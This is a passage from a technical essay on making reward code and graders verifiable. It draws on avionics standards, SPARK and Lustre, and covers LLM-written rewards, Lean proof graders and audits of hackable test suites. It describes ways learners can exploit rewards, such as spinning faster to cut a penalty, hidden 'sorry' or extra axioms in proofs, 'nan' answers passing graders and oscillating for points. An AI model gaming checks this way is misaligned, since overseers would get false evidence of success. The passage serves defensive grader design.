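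Airbus worked this way before DO-333 existed, under a special agreement with the certification authorities. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes "unit proof", which replaced some of the unit testing on the A380, A400M and A350. During design, an engineer writes the requirements for each C function as preconditions, postconditions and permitted data flows. After coding, a proof tool checks the function against them. Airbus found that this took less effort overall than unit testing, largely because the tool could repeat the proofs after each change. These are the companies' own accounts, but the potential savings were large, because avionics projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development.

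Structural coverage makes no sense for a proof, which executes nothing, so DO-333 substitutes other checks. The developers must:

- justify every assumption behind the proofs, such as the range of a sensor;
- show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition;
- show that no output depends on data it should not depend on;
- look for code that corresponds to no requirement, by review or by some analysis other than a formal one.

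The developers must also show that what they proved about the source holds for the machine code. A qualified or verified compiler can help, as CompCert did for the ATR airliners. AdaCore suggests another method for SPARK, whose contracts are executable. The developers run their integration tests once with the contracts switched on as run-time checks. If no check fails, they have some evidence that the compiler translated the code faithfully.

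A separate supplement, DO-331, covers software that engineers design as models, for instance in SCADE. It lets them replace some reviews of the design with simulations of the model. The FAA expects applicants to list each objective they intend to satisfy by simulation and justify in detail why simulation is enough. The rest of DO-178C still applies when either supplement is used.

### What analysts found in military aircraft

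These rules describe the evidence that developers must produce. The best-known figures on whether the restrictions reduce faults come from Britain, where the Ministry of Defence commissioned independent analysis of aircraft software, often after its developers had finished it. *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003) summarises the results for systems that ranged from flight and engine control to anti-skid brakes, and from 3,000 to 300,000 lines. The table gives lines of code per anomaly, so higher figures are better.

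| Language | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | 6–38 | 80 (generated code) |
| Pascal | 6 | 20 | 20 |
| PL/M | – | 50 | – |
| Ada | 20 | 40 | 210 (generated code) |
| Lucol | – | 80 | – |
| SPARK | – | 250 | – |

German concluded that SPARK was the most reliable choice for safety-critical software and that developers should avoid C.

About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. German put the safety-critical software of a typical military aircraft at about 500,000 lines. At one anomaly per 40 lines, software of that size would contain 12,500 anomalies, of which about 125 would affect safety.

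The analysts also found no discernible difference in anomaly rates between code developed to Level A and Level B of DO-178B. Since MC/DC is one of the main things that Level A adds, German took this as evidence against the common objection that well-tested software does not need static analysis. The result suggests that more testing leaves many of these anomalies in place. It does not show that MC/DC is useless, because testers look for wrong outputs and would not catch an anomaly that never changes an output. German also gives no sample sizes or margins of error for the comparison, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

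### How much the language explains

The programs in the table differed in much more than language, so the table doesn't show that rewriting an Ada program in SPARK would remove five-sixths of its anomalies. Different teams wrote the programs for different purposes, and a team that chooses SPARK has probably also invested in careful specification.

The programs had also received different amounts of checking before the analysts saw them. *SPARK*, a brochure from Praxis Critical Systems, the company that then sold SPARK, describes the analysis of the C-130J. The aircraft's developers had already run the SPARK tool on their code and corrected what it found, so analysts who then looked for similar faults were bound to find fewer. The low count is evidence for writing in SPARK and using its tool, but it does not separate the effect of the language from that of the checking.

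The comparison also depends heavily on what counts as an anomaly, which German does not define. The term seems to cover whatever the analysis flagged, from dangerous errors to code that could never run. If it included breaches of coding rules, the comparison would be biased against C, for which German mentions some 220 suggested rules, compared with about 80 for the 1983 version of Ada. Most rule violations in the television software Boogerd and Moonen studied were not known faults. Lines of code are also an inconsistent unit, since one line may accomplish more in one language than in another.

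The table suggests that language is only one of the factors affecting anomaly rates. The best generated C had one anomaly per 80 lines, half the rate of average Ada, and the best generated Ada came close to SPARK.

Praxis makes stronger claims about the C-130J. According to the brochure, SPARK code had a tenth of the residual errors of Ada code, which in turn had a tenth of those of C. Together these imply a hundredfold difference between SPARK and C. German's averages give much smaller ratios:

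| Comparison | Praxis's claim | German's averages |
|---|---|---|
| SPARK and Ada | 10 times | 6.25 times |
| Ada and C | 10 times | 1.05 to 6.7 times |
| SPARK and C | 100 times | 6.6 to 42 times |

The two sources may partly describe the same code, since German cites a paper on the C-130J analysis. Differences between systems could explain why one aircraft gave larger ratios than a collection. But Praxis had an obvious interest in the result, and the brochure gives no counts to check it against. The brochure's statement that Level A and Level B code had similar error rates also supports German's finding less than an independent study would.

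According to the brochure, analysts using static analysis found significant safety-critical errors in code that had already passed certification at Level A. This claim is more useful because it does not rest on a ratio, and it implies that certification had not ensured the code was free of serious errors.

No public dataset of similar size has replaced German's, which is now 23 years old and predates modern SPARK and current C analysers. Large studies of open-source software do not fill the gap. In 2014, Ray and colleagues reported links between language and defects across 729 projects on GitHub, but when Berger and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2019, most of the links disappeared and the rest were very small. Neither study included Ada, SPARK or code written to MISRA C. The case for a subset is therefore stronger for particular faults than for faults in general. For example, a completed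 Silver proof excludes division by zero, regardless of the average anomaly rate.

### Correct code and correct requirements

Moy and Ledinot reported in 2013 that nobody had attributed a death to faulty implementation of software requirements since DO-178B appeared in 1992. This record does not prove that the standard works, because aircraft also have backup systems and trained pilots. It also does not cover accidents in which software correctly implemented wrong requirements.

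None of the methods in this field can close that gap by itself. If an engineer converts 5 mm to the wrong sensor count and writes 510 in the requirement instead of 410, a proof will confirm that the code compares the sensor reading with 510, and so will tests that achieve full MC/DC. AdaCore states that SPARK's tools cannot verify that the requirements are correct, so people still have to review the contracts.

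Writing requirements formally helps expose some mistakes. *An experimental Study using ACSL and Frama-C* (2015) translated low-level requirements from an avionics project into contracts for C, and in doing so revealed several small deficiencies. Proof tools can also find requirements that contradict each other or leave some input uncovered. But Moy and Ledinot note that no formal method can detect every missing requirement, because a tool can compare the set only with what people have written down.

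### The Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, a function in the flight-control computers of the Boeing 737 MAX, is the clearest example of the difference. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. It contributed to the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

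In October 2019, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, published its final report on the Lion Air crash. One of the aircraft's two sensors read about 21 degrees too high because it was miscalibrated, and MCAS relied on that sensor alone. MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots brought it back up more than 20 times. The software issued the commands its design called for given that reading, so this behaviour did not require a coding error.

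In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had classified unintended activation of MCAS as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Boeing had tested such an activation in a simulator but had not simulated a faulty sensor as the cause, so the test pilots did not face the false stall warning and the alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings that the same fault would produce. The KNKT concluded that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond had been consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities convened by the FAA, added that MCAS had never been evaluated as a complete, integrated function in the certification documents.

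If Boeing had written MCAS in SPARK, a contract might have required the software to move the stabiliser by a specified amount when the measured angle exceeded a limit with the flaps up and the autopilot off. A proof that the code met this contract would have succeeded without detecting a wrong sensor reading. A range check on the sensor might also have missed the error, because an angle 21 degrees too high can still be physically possible. More testing would have compared the code with the same requirement.

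A more severe classification could have made a difference by changing the system's design. Airworthiness rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, so engineers who had recognised the danger could not have relied on one sensor. A model checker might also have exposed the problem if someone had used it to check whether one faulty sensor could make the system push the nose down repeatedly. But anyone who thought to check this would already have been close to finding the flaw.

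One fault in the MAX did come from software that failed to meet its requirements. Boeing intended every aircraft to show an alert when the two sensors disagreed. The display software delivered to Boeing showed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not bought. The KNKT listed the missing alert as a contributing factor because the alert might have helped mechanics identify the bad sensor after the previous flight. Checking the display software against Boeing's original requirement should have caught the fault.

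The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed what MCAS was supposed to do. The new version compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree too much. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can never move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column.

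## Restrictions that reward code already obeys

No certifier examines reward code, so the people who write it have had little reason to restrict their language for assurance. Some write in a subset anyway, usually because a compiler needs one to produce fast code or because a company wants to run its customers' programs safely. These restrictions would also make the code easier for a tool to check, but few such tools exist.

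### Weighted sums in simulators

A robot simulator may run thousands of copies of a robot at once, and the reward code returns one number per copy at every tick. mjlab's *Rewards*, the documentation of a robot-learning framework, describes the usual design, a weighted sum of named terms:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

In its example, staying alive has a weight of 1 and joint torque a weight of −0.0001. Each term is a Python function. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* has similar terms for NVIDIA's simulator, and each takes the whole simulated environment as an argument.

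The framework fixes only how the terms combine. If someone establishes the range of each term, the range of the total follows by arithmetic. But a term is ordinary Python, so it can read or change any part of the simulation. One of Isaac Lab's own terms shows why ranges matter. It counts the reasons, other than a time limit, that an attempt ended. A robot that falls over and leaves the permitted area at the same tick gets 2. With a weight of −10, the penalty is 20 points, though a user might have expected a yes-or-no value and a penalty of 10. A type checker wouldn't catch this, because 1 and 2 are both numbers.

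### Pure functions and fixed shapes

Several simulators use JAX, Google's library for fast numerical Python. To compile a function, JAX runs it once with placeholders instead of numbers, records the operations, and translates them into machine code.

This works only for some functions. JAX needs the shape of every array in advance, so it can't compile code that picks out the speeds of only the robots still standing, because their number varies. The programmer has to keep all the speeds and multiply those of fallen robots by 0. An ordinary `if` on a computed value also fails, because during compilation the value is a placeholder that is neither true nor false. The programmer instead computes both outcomes and selects one.

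JAX also requires pure functions, whose results depend only on their arguments and which have no side effects. SPARK's tool reports side effects in functions as errors, but JAX leaves purity largely to the programmer. Suppose a reward function reads a global variable, `effort_weight`, and the programmer changes it from 0.001 to 0.01 halfway through training. The compiled code may keep using 0.001, because JAX recorded that value when it compiled the function.

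JAX's record of a reward function would suit an analysis tool well because it lists typed operations on arrays of known size. Unless the programmer has used an open-ended loop, the number of operations is fixed and the function always finishes. However, JAX does not check the values. If a reward function reads element 12 of an array whose elements run from 0 to 11, JAX by default returns element 11 without a warning.

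### Eureka and its successors

Language models now write some reward code. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) made the approach well known. It gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, a learner trained on each one that ran, and GPT-4 revised the best one using statistics from the training. The resulting rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

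GPT-4 had to write the reward code in TorchScript, a subset of Python that the machine-learning library PyTorch can compile. Every variable in TorchScript has one fixed type, so the compiler can determine whether `speed * 2` multiplies a number or repeats text. The prompt also limited the function's inputs to variables that the environment already had, much like a `Global` contract in SPARK.

Ma and colleagues dealt with faulty code by generating many reward functions for each task. At least one of the first 16 ran for every task. Even if each function independently had a 70% chance of failing, all 16 would fail only about 0.3% of the time. But this method only removes functions that crash.

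One of their examples, for a robot hand turning an object, computes

r = 0.5·R + 0.3·D − 0.2·P

where R rewards the right orientation, D rewards fingertips close to the object, and P is a penalty on spin. All three lie between 0 and 1, so r lies between −0.2 and 0.8 as long as the inputs are ordinary numbers. A tool could work this out from the text. A type checker could not find the apparent mistake in P, which is 0 up to a spin speed s of 0.5 and exp(−5(s − 0.5)) above it. The penalty is almost 1 just over the threshold, 0.08 at a speed of 1, and 0.007 at 1.5. A learner that has crossed the threshold can therefore reduce its penalty by spinning the object faster. A contract stating that P never falls as s rises would have exposed this.

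Later systems use newer models and richer feedback. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) adds type annotations to the prompt and runs each function briefly to catch undefined variables and mismatched array sizes. *RDA* (2026) has a model look at the robot's behaviour as well as the statistics. For comparison, it runs a version of Eureka in which GPT-5 is instructed to scale every component to between 0 and 1. A model can fail to follow that instruction, but a range analysis could enforce the limit. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) runs Eureka's procedure with GPT-6 Astra and Isaac Lab, but with two rounds of two candidates instead of five rounds of 16.

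Analysis could also save computing time. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) found that Eureka often wrote the same function twice in one round under different names, such as `forward_velocity_reward` and `velocity_reward`. In a small enough language, a tool could recognise many such duplicates before both were used in training.

PyTorch's developers have since deprecated TorchScript, and Isaac Lab's reward terms are plain Python. A restriction that exists only for speed can disappear when a better compiler makes it unnecessary.

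*Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) restricts the language more deliberately. A model turns a goal, such as potting the 9-ball without touching a cushion, into a single expression built from yes-or-no tests for events in the simulation. The expression returns success or failure and a partial score between 0 and 1. Like a Lustre observer, it is short enough for a person to compare with the original request.

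### Hosted graders

In reinforcement fine-tuning, a customer supplies training questions and a grader, and an AI company uses them to train one of its models. OpenAI's *Graders* describes graders that match text, measure its similarity to a reference answer, get a score from another model, or run Python. Another type combines the scores from other graders in a formula.

The formula language is tiny. It has five operators (`+`, `-`, `*`, `/` and `^`) and eight functions (`min`, `max`, `abs`, `floor`, `ceil`, `exp`, `sqrt` and `log`), with no loops or memory. In OpenAI's example, a grader for contact details computes

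`(name + email) / 2`

where `name` is a similarity from 0 to 1 and `email` is 0 or 1. The total therefore lies between 0 and 1, and an answer with the wrong email address gets at most 0.5. A simple range analysis could derive both facts. It would also flag a formula such as `accuracy / (1 - similarity)`, which divides by zero when the similarity is 1 and multiplies the accuracy by 1,000 when it is 0.999. OpenAI documents error reports for formulas that do not parse and for invalid variables, which are much weaker checks.

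Even a simple text match can accept a wrong answer. The `like` operation accepts any answer that contains the reference text, so "eyes" passes when the reference is "yes".

Python graders are restricted in the resources they can use, but not in the language. The code must be smaller than 256 kB, and it runs without network access for at most two minutes, with up to 2 GB of memory, 1 GB of disk space and two processor cores. The sandbox enforces these limits while the grader runs, so nobody has to prove beforehand that the grader will finish. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, an outside review, found that there are few types of grader, but that they are general in practice.

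If a Python grader crashes or returns an invalid number, the answer scores 0. This rule does not catch the arithmetic grader that gives full marks for "nan", because that grader returns a valid 1. Scoring errors as 0 can also hide a broken grader, since its zeros look the same as those for wrong answers. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which trains coding agents, reports failed set-ups separately for this reason.

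OpenAI is closing this service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start after 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers cannot create new jobs from 6 January 2027. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes the same formula language and a nearly identical sandbox, and Microsoft still offered both in June 2026. It was also testing a grader that calls a program on the customer's own server, where neither restriction would apply to the reward code.

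Graders for coding agents need another kind of isolation because they run code that the learner wrote. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), that code runs as a user without permission to read the expected outputs or write to the reward file. The grader stops all the agent's processes before computing the score. For speed tasks, it also builds its own timing program and generates fresh inputs. These measures protect the grader from tampering but cannot establish that its tests are correct.

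### Lean as a grader

Proof checkers are the strictest graders. In Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a finished proof. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) gives a language model a reward of 1 if Lean accepts its whole proof and 0 otherwise, and also scores individual steps separately.

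A Lean file can compile without proving what it should. The word `sorry` stands for a missing proof, and Lean accepts it with a warning. A file can also declare the desired result as an axiom, or prove an easier theorem under the same name. Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026), in *AXLE*, describe a grader that rejects all of these, along with code marked `unsafe`. It permits only three axioms:

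- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal;
- `Quot.sound`: if we group related objects together, related objects belong to the same group;
- `Classical.choice`: we can pick an element from any type that has one.

A score of 1 is then supposed to mean that the kernel accepted a proof of the given statement from these axioms alone. AXLE leaves one gap for speed. Lean lets programs extend the language, and such a program can add a theorem without sending it through the kernel. Two stricter tools, SafeVerify and Comparator, check everything again but take longer. On 1,000 real requests, SafeVerify's median time was about 10 times AXLE's, and Comparator's was about 99 times AXLE's. The difference matters when each training step produces thousands of proofs.

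Some graders first search the text for forbidden words such as `axiom` and `unsafe`, as *FATE* (2025) does. A more reliable check is to have Lean list the axioms a proof depends on, including those it inherits from other theorems. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) did this for every accepted proof from three models and found no hidden `sorry` in the proofs from two of them, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a small version of Kimina-Prover. But *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) points out that this check misses assumptions written into the theorem itself. For example, "If Goldbach's conjecture is true, then Goldbach's conjecture is true" can be proved without any extra axiom. AXLE avoids this problem by comparing the theorem with a statement fixed in advance.

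The kernel cannot check whether that statement is the right one. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran static checkers on about 10,000 Lean problems from five benchmarks and their variants. In Lean, 2 divided by 0 is 0, and so is 2 − 3 if the numbers are natural numbers. The checkers look for operations with special cases like these, try to prove that the special case cannot arise, and report the operations where the proof fails. They produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a machine-checkable proof of a defect. Many problems appear in several variants and some findings are false alarms, so these figures do not give an error rate.

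One problem required a number to be the smallest period of a sequence, but it was easy to prove in Lean that a smaller one existed. The problem's conditions were therefore contradictory, so any conclusion followed from them, as it would from a contradictory precondition in SPARK. A model trained on that problem would get full reward for finding the contradiction.

Similar rules apply when the learner writes specifications for programs. *SpecRL* (2026) gives 0 to an answer that contains `assume`, alters the program, or offers a trivial specification such as `ensures true`. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives partial credit to programs that compile but fail verification, so the average score can rise even if no more programs are correct.

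### Rewards generated from requirements

Engineers can also generate reward code from a formal requirement. MathWorks' *Generate Reward Function from a Model Verification Block* does this for a water tank in Simulink, a program for modelling control systems as block diagrams. The level must rise from 1 to 2, and the verification block sets these limits:

| Time | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
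| First 2 seconds | 0.95 | 2.10 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 1.80 | 2.10 |
| After 5 seconds | 1.98 | 2.02 |

The generated function returns 0 while the level is within the limits and a negative number otherwise, so a total of 0 for a run means the controller met the requirement at every sampled moment. Most weighted sums are much harder to interpret.

The engineer then edits the code. In the example, the penalty's weight goes from 1 to 10, and the penalty now grows with the square of the violation. These changes preserve the meaning of 0, which is easy to see only because they are small. MathWorks calls the generated function a starting point and does not describe a way to check that an edited version still matches the block.

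The generated file also contains a marker that makes MATLAB's editor warn about constructs that MATLAB cannot compile to C, so this reward code gets some static analysis. MathWorks' *Define Reward and Observation Signals* adds a rule, like Lustre's causality check, that a reward may depend on the current action but not on the next one. The software enforces this rule for environments written in MATLAB. In Simulink, engineers must themselves avoid feeding an action straight into the observation, because this can create an equation that the simulator cannot solve.

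Another restricted notation is the reward machine, a finite state machine that gives rewards as events occur, such as when a robot picks up a cup and later when it puts the cup on a table. A model checker can fully explore a reward machine with few states. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) connects reward machines to a logic for signals that change over time, and *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) uses a language designed for monitoring running programs.

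Two projects support mathematical reasoning about expected reward. *Highly Incremental* (2026) adds a `reward` statement to a small language for programs that make random choices, and calculates the expected total by working backwards from the end of the program. If a program gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, its expected reward is 3. The language in *Scaling Optimization Over Uncertainty via Compilation* (2025) is stricter. It has only true-or-false values, and its type system separates logic from random choices and rewards. Both projects require the model of the environment to be written in the same small language as the reward, which rules out an ordinary robot simulator.

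### Tools that check reward code

There is almost no published work on verifying ordinary reward code. Apart from compiler checks, nobody appears to have published a type checker, prover or static analyser for the reward functions of robot simulators. When static analysers are used in training, they usually supply the reward. For example, *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) uses one to score code that a model has written.

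Most existing tools test graders instead of proving properties of them. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated right and wrong answers and compared the verdicts of a lax grader and a strict one. A deliberately faulty maths grader, which accepted the first number in a response, passed 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a "Final answer" marker cut this to 28, and tighter number parsing cut it to 0.

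Ray also tested existing graders. The open-source math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. Those 10 mentioned the right number without presenting it as the final answer, and they count as wrong only under Ray's stricter rule. An alternative accepted none of the 60 but could parse only 76 of 100 responses, compared with 90 for math-verify. Ray acknowledges that a false-positive rate of zero applies only to the generated cases. *Gaia2* (2026) tests its grader similarly, by changing correct sequences of actions in ways that should or should not affect the verdict.

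For coding tasks, the reward often depends on a test suite, which may be too weak or wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) looked for weak tests by asking a model to write code that passed them but behaved differently from the reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. A low success rate may therefore reflect a weak model rather than strong tests.

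*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) comes closest to formal verification. It checks for tests that contradict the task description. One agent translates the description into a Lean specification without seeing the tests, another translates the tests, and a third connects the two. If the specification fails a test, Lean's kernel can certify the conflict.

The researchers tested SpecGuard on coding tasks whose tests they had deliberately corrupted. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it certified 51.1% of the conflicts and wrongly reported no conflict in 8.1%, compared with 39.8% for a model that simply judged each task. But it raised more false alarms on uncorrupted tasks, 6.0% against 2.3%. Of 22 real conflicts from GitHub, it reported nine and certified eight.

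A certificate is reliable only if the translations behind it are accurate, and a manual audit found 52 of 60 certificates faithful to the original tasks. SpecGuard also cannot detect tests whose only fault is being too weak, because a correct program passes them and there is no contradiction to prove. The arithmetic grader that accepts "nan" is too weak in this way.

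## One reward function under all three disciplines

We can compare MISRA-style rules, SPARK and Lustre on one small reward function, invented for the purpose. A robot starts 10 m from a goal. At each step it earns

max(0, previous distance − current distance),

which is one point for every metre by which it has come closer, and nothing if it has moved away. Reaching the goal earns 20 points and ends the run.

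### Three defects in a few lines of Python

A programmer in a hurry might write:

```python
previous = 10.0                    # metres from the goal

def reward(distance, elapsed, at_goal):
    global previous
    speed = (previous - distance) / elapsed
    previous = distance
    bonus = 20 if at_goal else 0
    return max(0, speed) + bonus
```

The simulator normally calls `reward` once a second, beginning when the robot is at its starting point. In a one-second step, the speed in metres per second equals the number of metres gained. The programmer divides by the elapsed time so that an occasional longer step doesn't earn a larger reward.

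Nothing clears `previous` between runs. If a failed run ends 15 m from the goal, the next one begins with 15 − 10 = 5 points before the robot has moved. A test of a single run would not reveal this, because `previous` starts at the correct value of 10.

If the simulator reports the same moment twice, the elapsed time is zero and the division fails. With ordinary Python numbers, the program stops with an error, but with numbers from NumPy, a widely used numerical library, 0 divided by 0 gives "nan" and a warning, and training continues.

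The "nan" is then passed to `max`, whose result depends on the order of its arguments. Python keeps the first argument unless a later one is greater, and "nan" is neither greater nor less than any number. `max(0, nan)` is therefore 0, which makes the robot seem to have stood still, while `max(nan, 0)` is "nan", which can spread from the reward to every number the learner has stored. Belopolsky (2011) reported the same inconsistency in `min`, and Python's developers closed the report as "not a bug" because Python doesn't guarantee the result of either function for values without a total order. Users disagree about the right result. Edwards (2008), in *When is min(a, b) != min(b, a)?*, wanted "nan", whereas Larose, in *Inconsistent results for min() and max() with math.nan as argument*, preferred to ignore "nan" unless every argument is "nan".

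### A MISRA-style rule list for Python

There is no MISRA Python, but ISO/IEC (2024) drafted a guide to the language's vulnerabilities that lists 15 main ways to avoid them. The guide expects each organisation to turn this advice into a coding standard of its own. For reward code, a short one might look like this:

| | Rule | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reward function uses only its parameters, its local variables, named constants and approved functions | Required |
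| 2 | No parameter has a default value that the program can modify, such as a list | Required |
| 3 | Every parameter and result has a type annotation, and a type checker reports no errors | Required |
| 4 | No `eval` or `exec`, and no replacing of functions while the program runs | Mandatory |
| 5 | Every loop has a fixed number of passes, and no function calls itself | Required |
| 6 | The function tests that a variable is greater than zero before dividing by it | Required |
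| 7 | The function tests every floating-point parameter with `isfinite` before using it | Mandatory |
| 8 | Every `except` names the error it handles | Required |

Rules 1, 3, 4 and 8 adapt the guide's advice, sometimes making it stricter. The guide discourages hidden references to global variables, for example, but doesn't forbid all use of them. Rule 5 comes from Holzmann's rules for C.

A checker for rule 1 would compare the names a function uses with the names it is allowed to use. Pylint's *global-statement / W0603* is not enough, because it flags only functions that update a global variable through Python's `global` statement. A programmer could store the distance in a global dictionary with `state["previous"] = distance`, which does not require that statement.

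Rule 2 also stops a programmer from hiding the previous distance in a default argument. ISO/IEC give the example of a function that adds an element to its default argument, an empty list. Python creates the list only once, so it grows with every call that relies on the default.

Rule 7 resembles a required MISRA C directive against undetected infinities and "nan". MathWorks' *MISRA C:2012 D4.15* describes a checker that reports a computed value if the program passes it to another function without calling `isfinite`. It does not report a value used in a comparison, so it could miss a C version of `reward` that compared `speed` with 0. Rule 7 applies to parameters however the function uses them, so it is cruder but easier to check.

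Under these rules, the function becomes:

```python
from math import isfinite

def reward(previous: float, distance: float,
           elapsed: float, at_goal: bool) -> float:
    if not (isfinite(previous) and isfinite(distance)
            and isfinite(elapsed)):
        raise ValueError("input is not a finite number")
    if elapsed <= 0.0:
        raise ValueError("no time has passed")
    speed = (previous - distance) / elapsed
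    bonus = 20.0 if at_goal else 0.0
    return max(0.0, speed) + bonus
```

The previous distance is now a parameter, so the calling code has to store it. That code may still pass 15 at the start of a new run, but a reviewer can see where the number comes from.

Rule 6 also leaves overflow possible. An elapsed time of 10⁻³¹⁰ seconds is greater than zero, but dividing a gain of 1 m by it gives a result too large for a floating-point number, so Python returns infinity. No real step is that short, but a faulty clock could report one.

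### The SPARK version

In SPARK, the programmer gives each quantity a range:

```ada
subtype Metres  is Float range 0.0 .. 100.0;
subtype Seconds is Float range 0.5 .. 10.0;
subtype Points  is Float range 0.0 .. 220.0;

function Reward (Previous, Distance : Metres;
                 Elapsed            : Seconds;
                 At_Goal            : Boolean) return Points
is (Float'Max (0.0, (Previous - Distance) / Elapsed)
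    + (if At_Goal then 20.0 else 0.0))
with
  Global  => null,
  Depends => (Reward'Result =>
                (Previous, Distance, Elapsed, At_Goal));
```

If the programmer had copied the Python function and its global variable, SPARK's tool would have rejected the code, because an ordinary SPARK function cannot change a global variable. The programmer could have written a procedure instead and declared in its contract that it reads and updates `Previous`. The code would then have matched its contract, but the reward would again have included the 5 false points.

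The division is safe because `Elapsed` is at least 0.5. If the range started at 0, the tool would report a possible division by zero. The lower limit also excludes the very short steps that rule 6 allows. The largest possible gain is 100 m in half a second, which gives 200 points, or 220 with the bonus. The result therefore fits the range of `Points`. The programmer may need to add assertions to help the provers with the floating-point division.

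NaN is not between 0 and 100, so it cannot be a valid `Metres`. But if the simulator is written in another language, the program has to check the simulator's values before the call, as with the raw sensor value in `Find_Peak`.

### The Lustre version

The Lustre node computes the previous distance with `pre`, and a Boolean input, `start`, marks the first tick of each run:

```
node Reward (distance, elapsed: real; at_goal, start: bool)
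returns (progress, r: real);
var previous, speed: real;
let
  previous = distance ->
             if start then distance else pre distance;
  speed = (previous - distance) / elapsed;
  progress = if speed > 0.0 then speed else 0.0;
  r = progress + (if at_goal then 20.0 else 0.0);
tel
```

The initialisation check prevents one form of the mistake. If the programmer wrote only `previous = pre distance`, the first reward would depend on an undefined value, and the SCADE compiler would reject the program. But `previous = distance -> pre distance` passes the check and is still wrong from the second run onwards. Suppose the first run ends at tick 5, when the robot is 15 m away:

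| Tick | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `start` | false | false | true | false |
| `distance` | 14 | 15 | 10 | 9 |
| `progress` with the reset | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `progress` without the reset | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

SCADE 6 users can leave `start` out of the node and write `restart Reward every start` where they call it. The correct version is short, but no check reports a missing `restart`.

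The other two defects also pass. None of the four checks that Colaço and colleagues describe examines whether a divisor can be zero. If `elapsed` and the distance gained are both 0, the generated code computes "nan". The test `speed > 0.0` is then false, so the node reports no progress, which hides the problem.

| Defect | Python with the rule list | SPARK | Lustre with SCADE's checks |
|---|---|---|---|
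| Distance left over from the last run | Rule 1 rejects the global variable, but the caller can pass an old value | Flow analysis rejects the global variable, but the caller can pass an old value | The initialisation check covers the first run only |
| Division by zero | Rule 6 requires a test | Proof from the range of `Elapsed` | Missed |
| "Nan" in `max` | Rule 7 requires a test | The ranges exclude it, except in values from outside SPARK | Missed |
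| Points for going back and forth | Missed | Missed | Missed |

### Fifty points for going nowhere

The last defect is in the formula itself. A robot that walks straight to the goal in steps of 1 m earns 30 points, 10 for progress and 20 for arriving. A robot that alternates between stepping 1 m forward and 1 m back earns a point for each step forward and loses nothing for each step back. After 100 steps it has earned 50 points and is back where it started.

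The best plan for a run of 100 steps combines the two. The robot takes 55 steps forward and 45 back, reaches the goal on the last step, and earns 55 + 20 = 75 points. Someone who only counted how often trained robots reached the goal might therefore see nothing wrong.

Every call returns the specified number, so no rule about individual operations can expose the fault. SPARK's range for `Points` does not expose it either, because the range limits the reward for one step and the problem is the sum over a whole run.

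A suitable requirement is that progress should never pay more than 10 points in a run, because the robot starts only 10 m from the goal. As a synchronous observer, this is:

```
node Bounded (progress: real; start: bool) returns (ok: bool);
var total: real;
let
  total = progress ->
          if start then progress else pre total + progress;
  ok = total <= 10.0;
tel
```

The engineer also has to state some assumptions, or a model checker will find irrelevant violations, such as a run that starts 50 m away. Here the assumptions are that every run starts at 10 m, the distance is never negative, the robot moves at most 1 m per step, and every step lasts exactly one second. With a fixed step duration, the tool avoids dividing one variable by another, which its solvers handle badly.

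Going back and forth breaks the requirement at step 21:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … | 19 | 20 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `distance` | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | … | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| `progress` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `total` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | … | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| `ok` | true | true | true | true | … | true | true | false |

A model checker that tries short traces first would find a violation in 12 steps. For instance, the robot could step back once, to 11 m, and then walk to the goal, earning 11 points for progress. This looks harmless, so an engineer might raise the limit to 11. The tool would then return a trace with two steps back. Someone still has to recognise from the pattern that the formula is wrong, not the limit.

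### Removing the max

If we remove the `max`, a step away from the goal costs as much as a step towards it earns. Let dₜ be the distance after step t, and let the run last T steps. The progress reward for the whole run is

(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ), with t = T in the last term.

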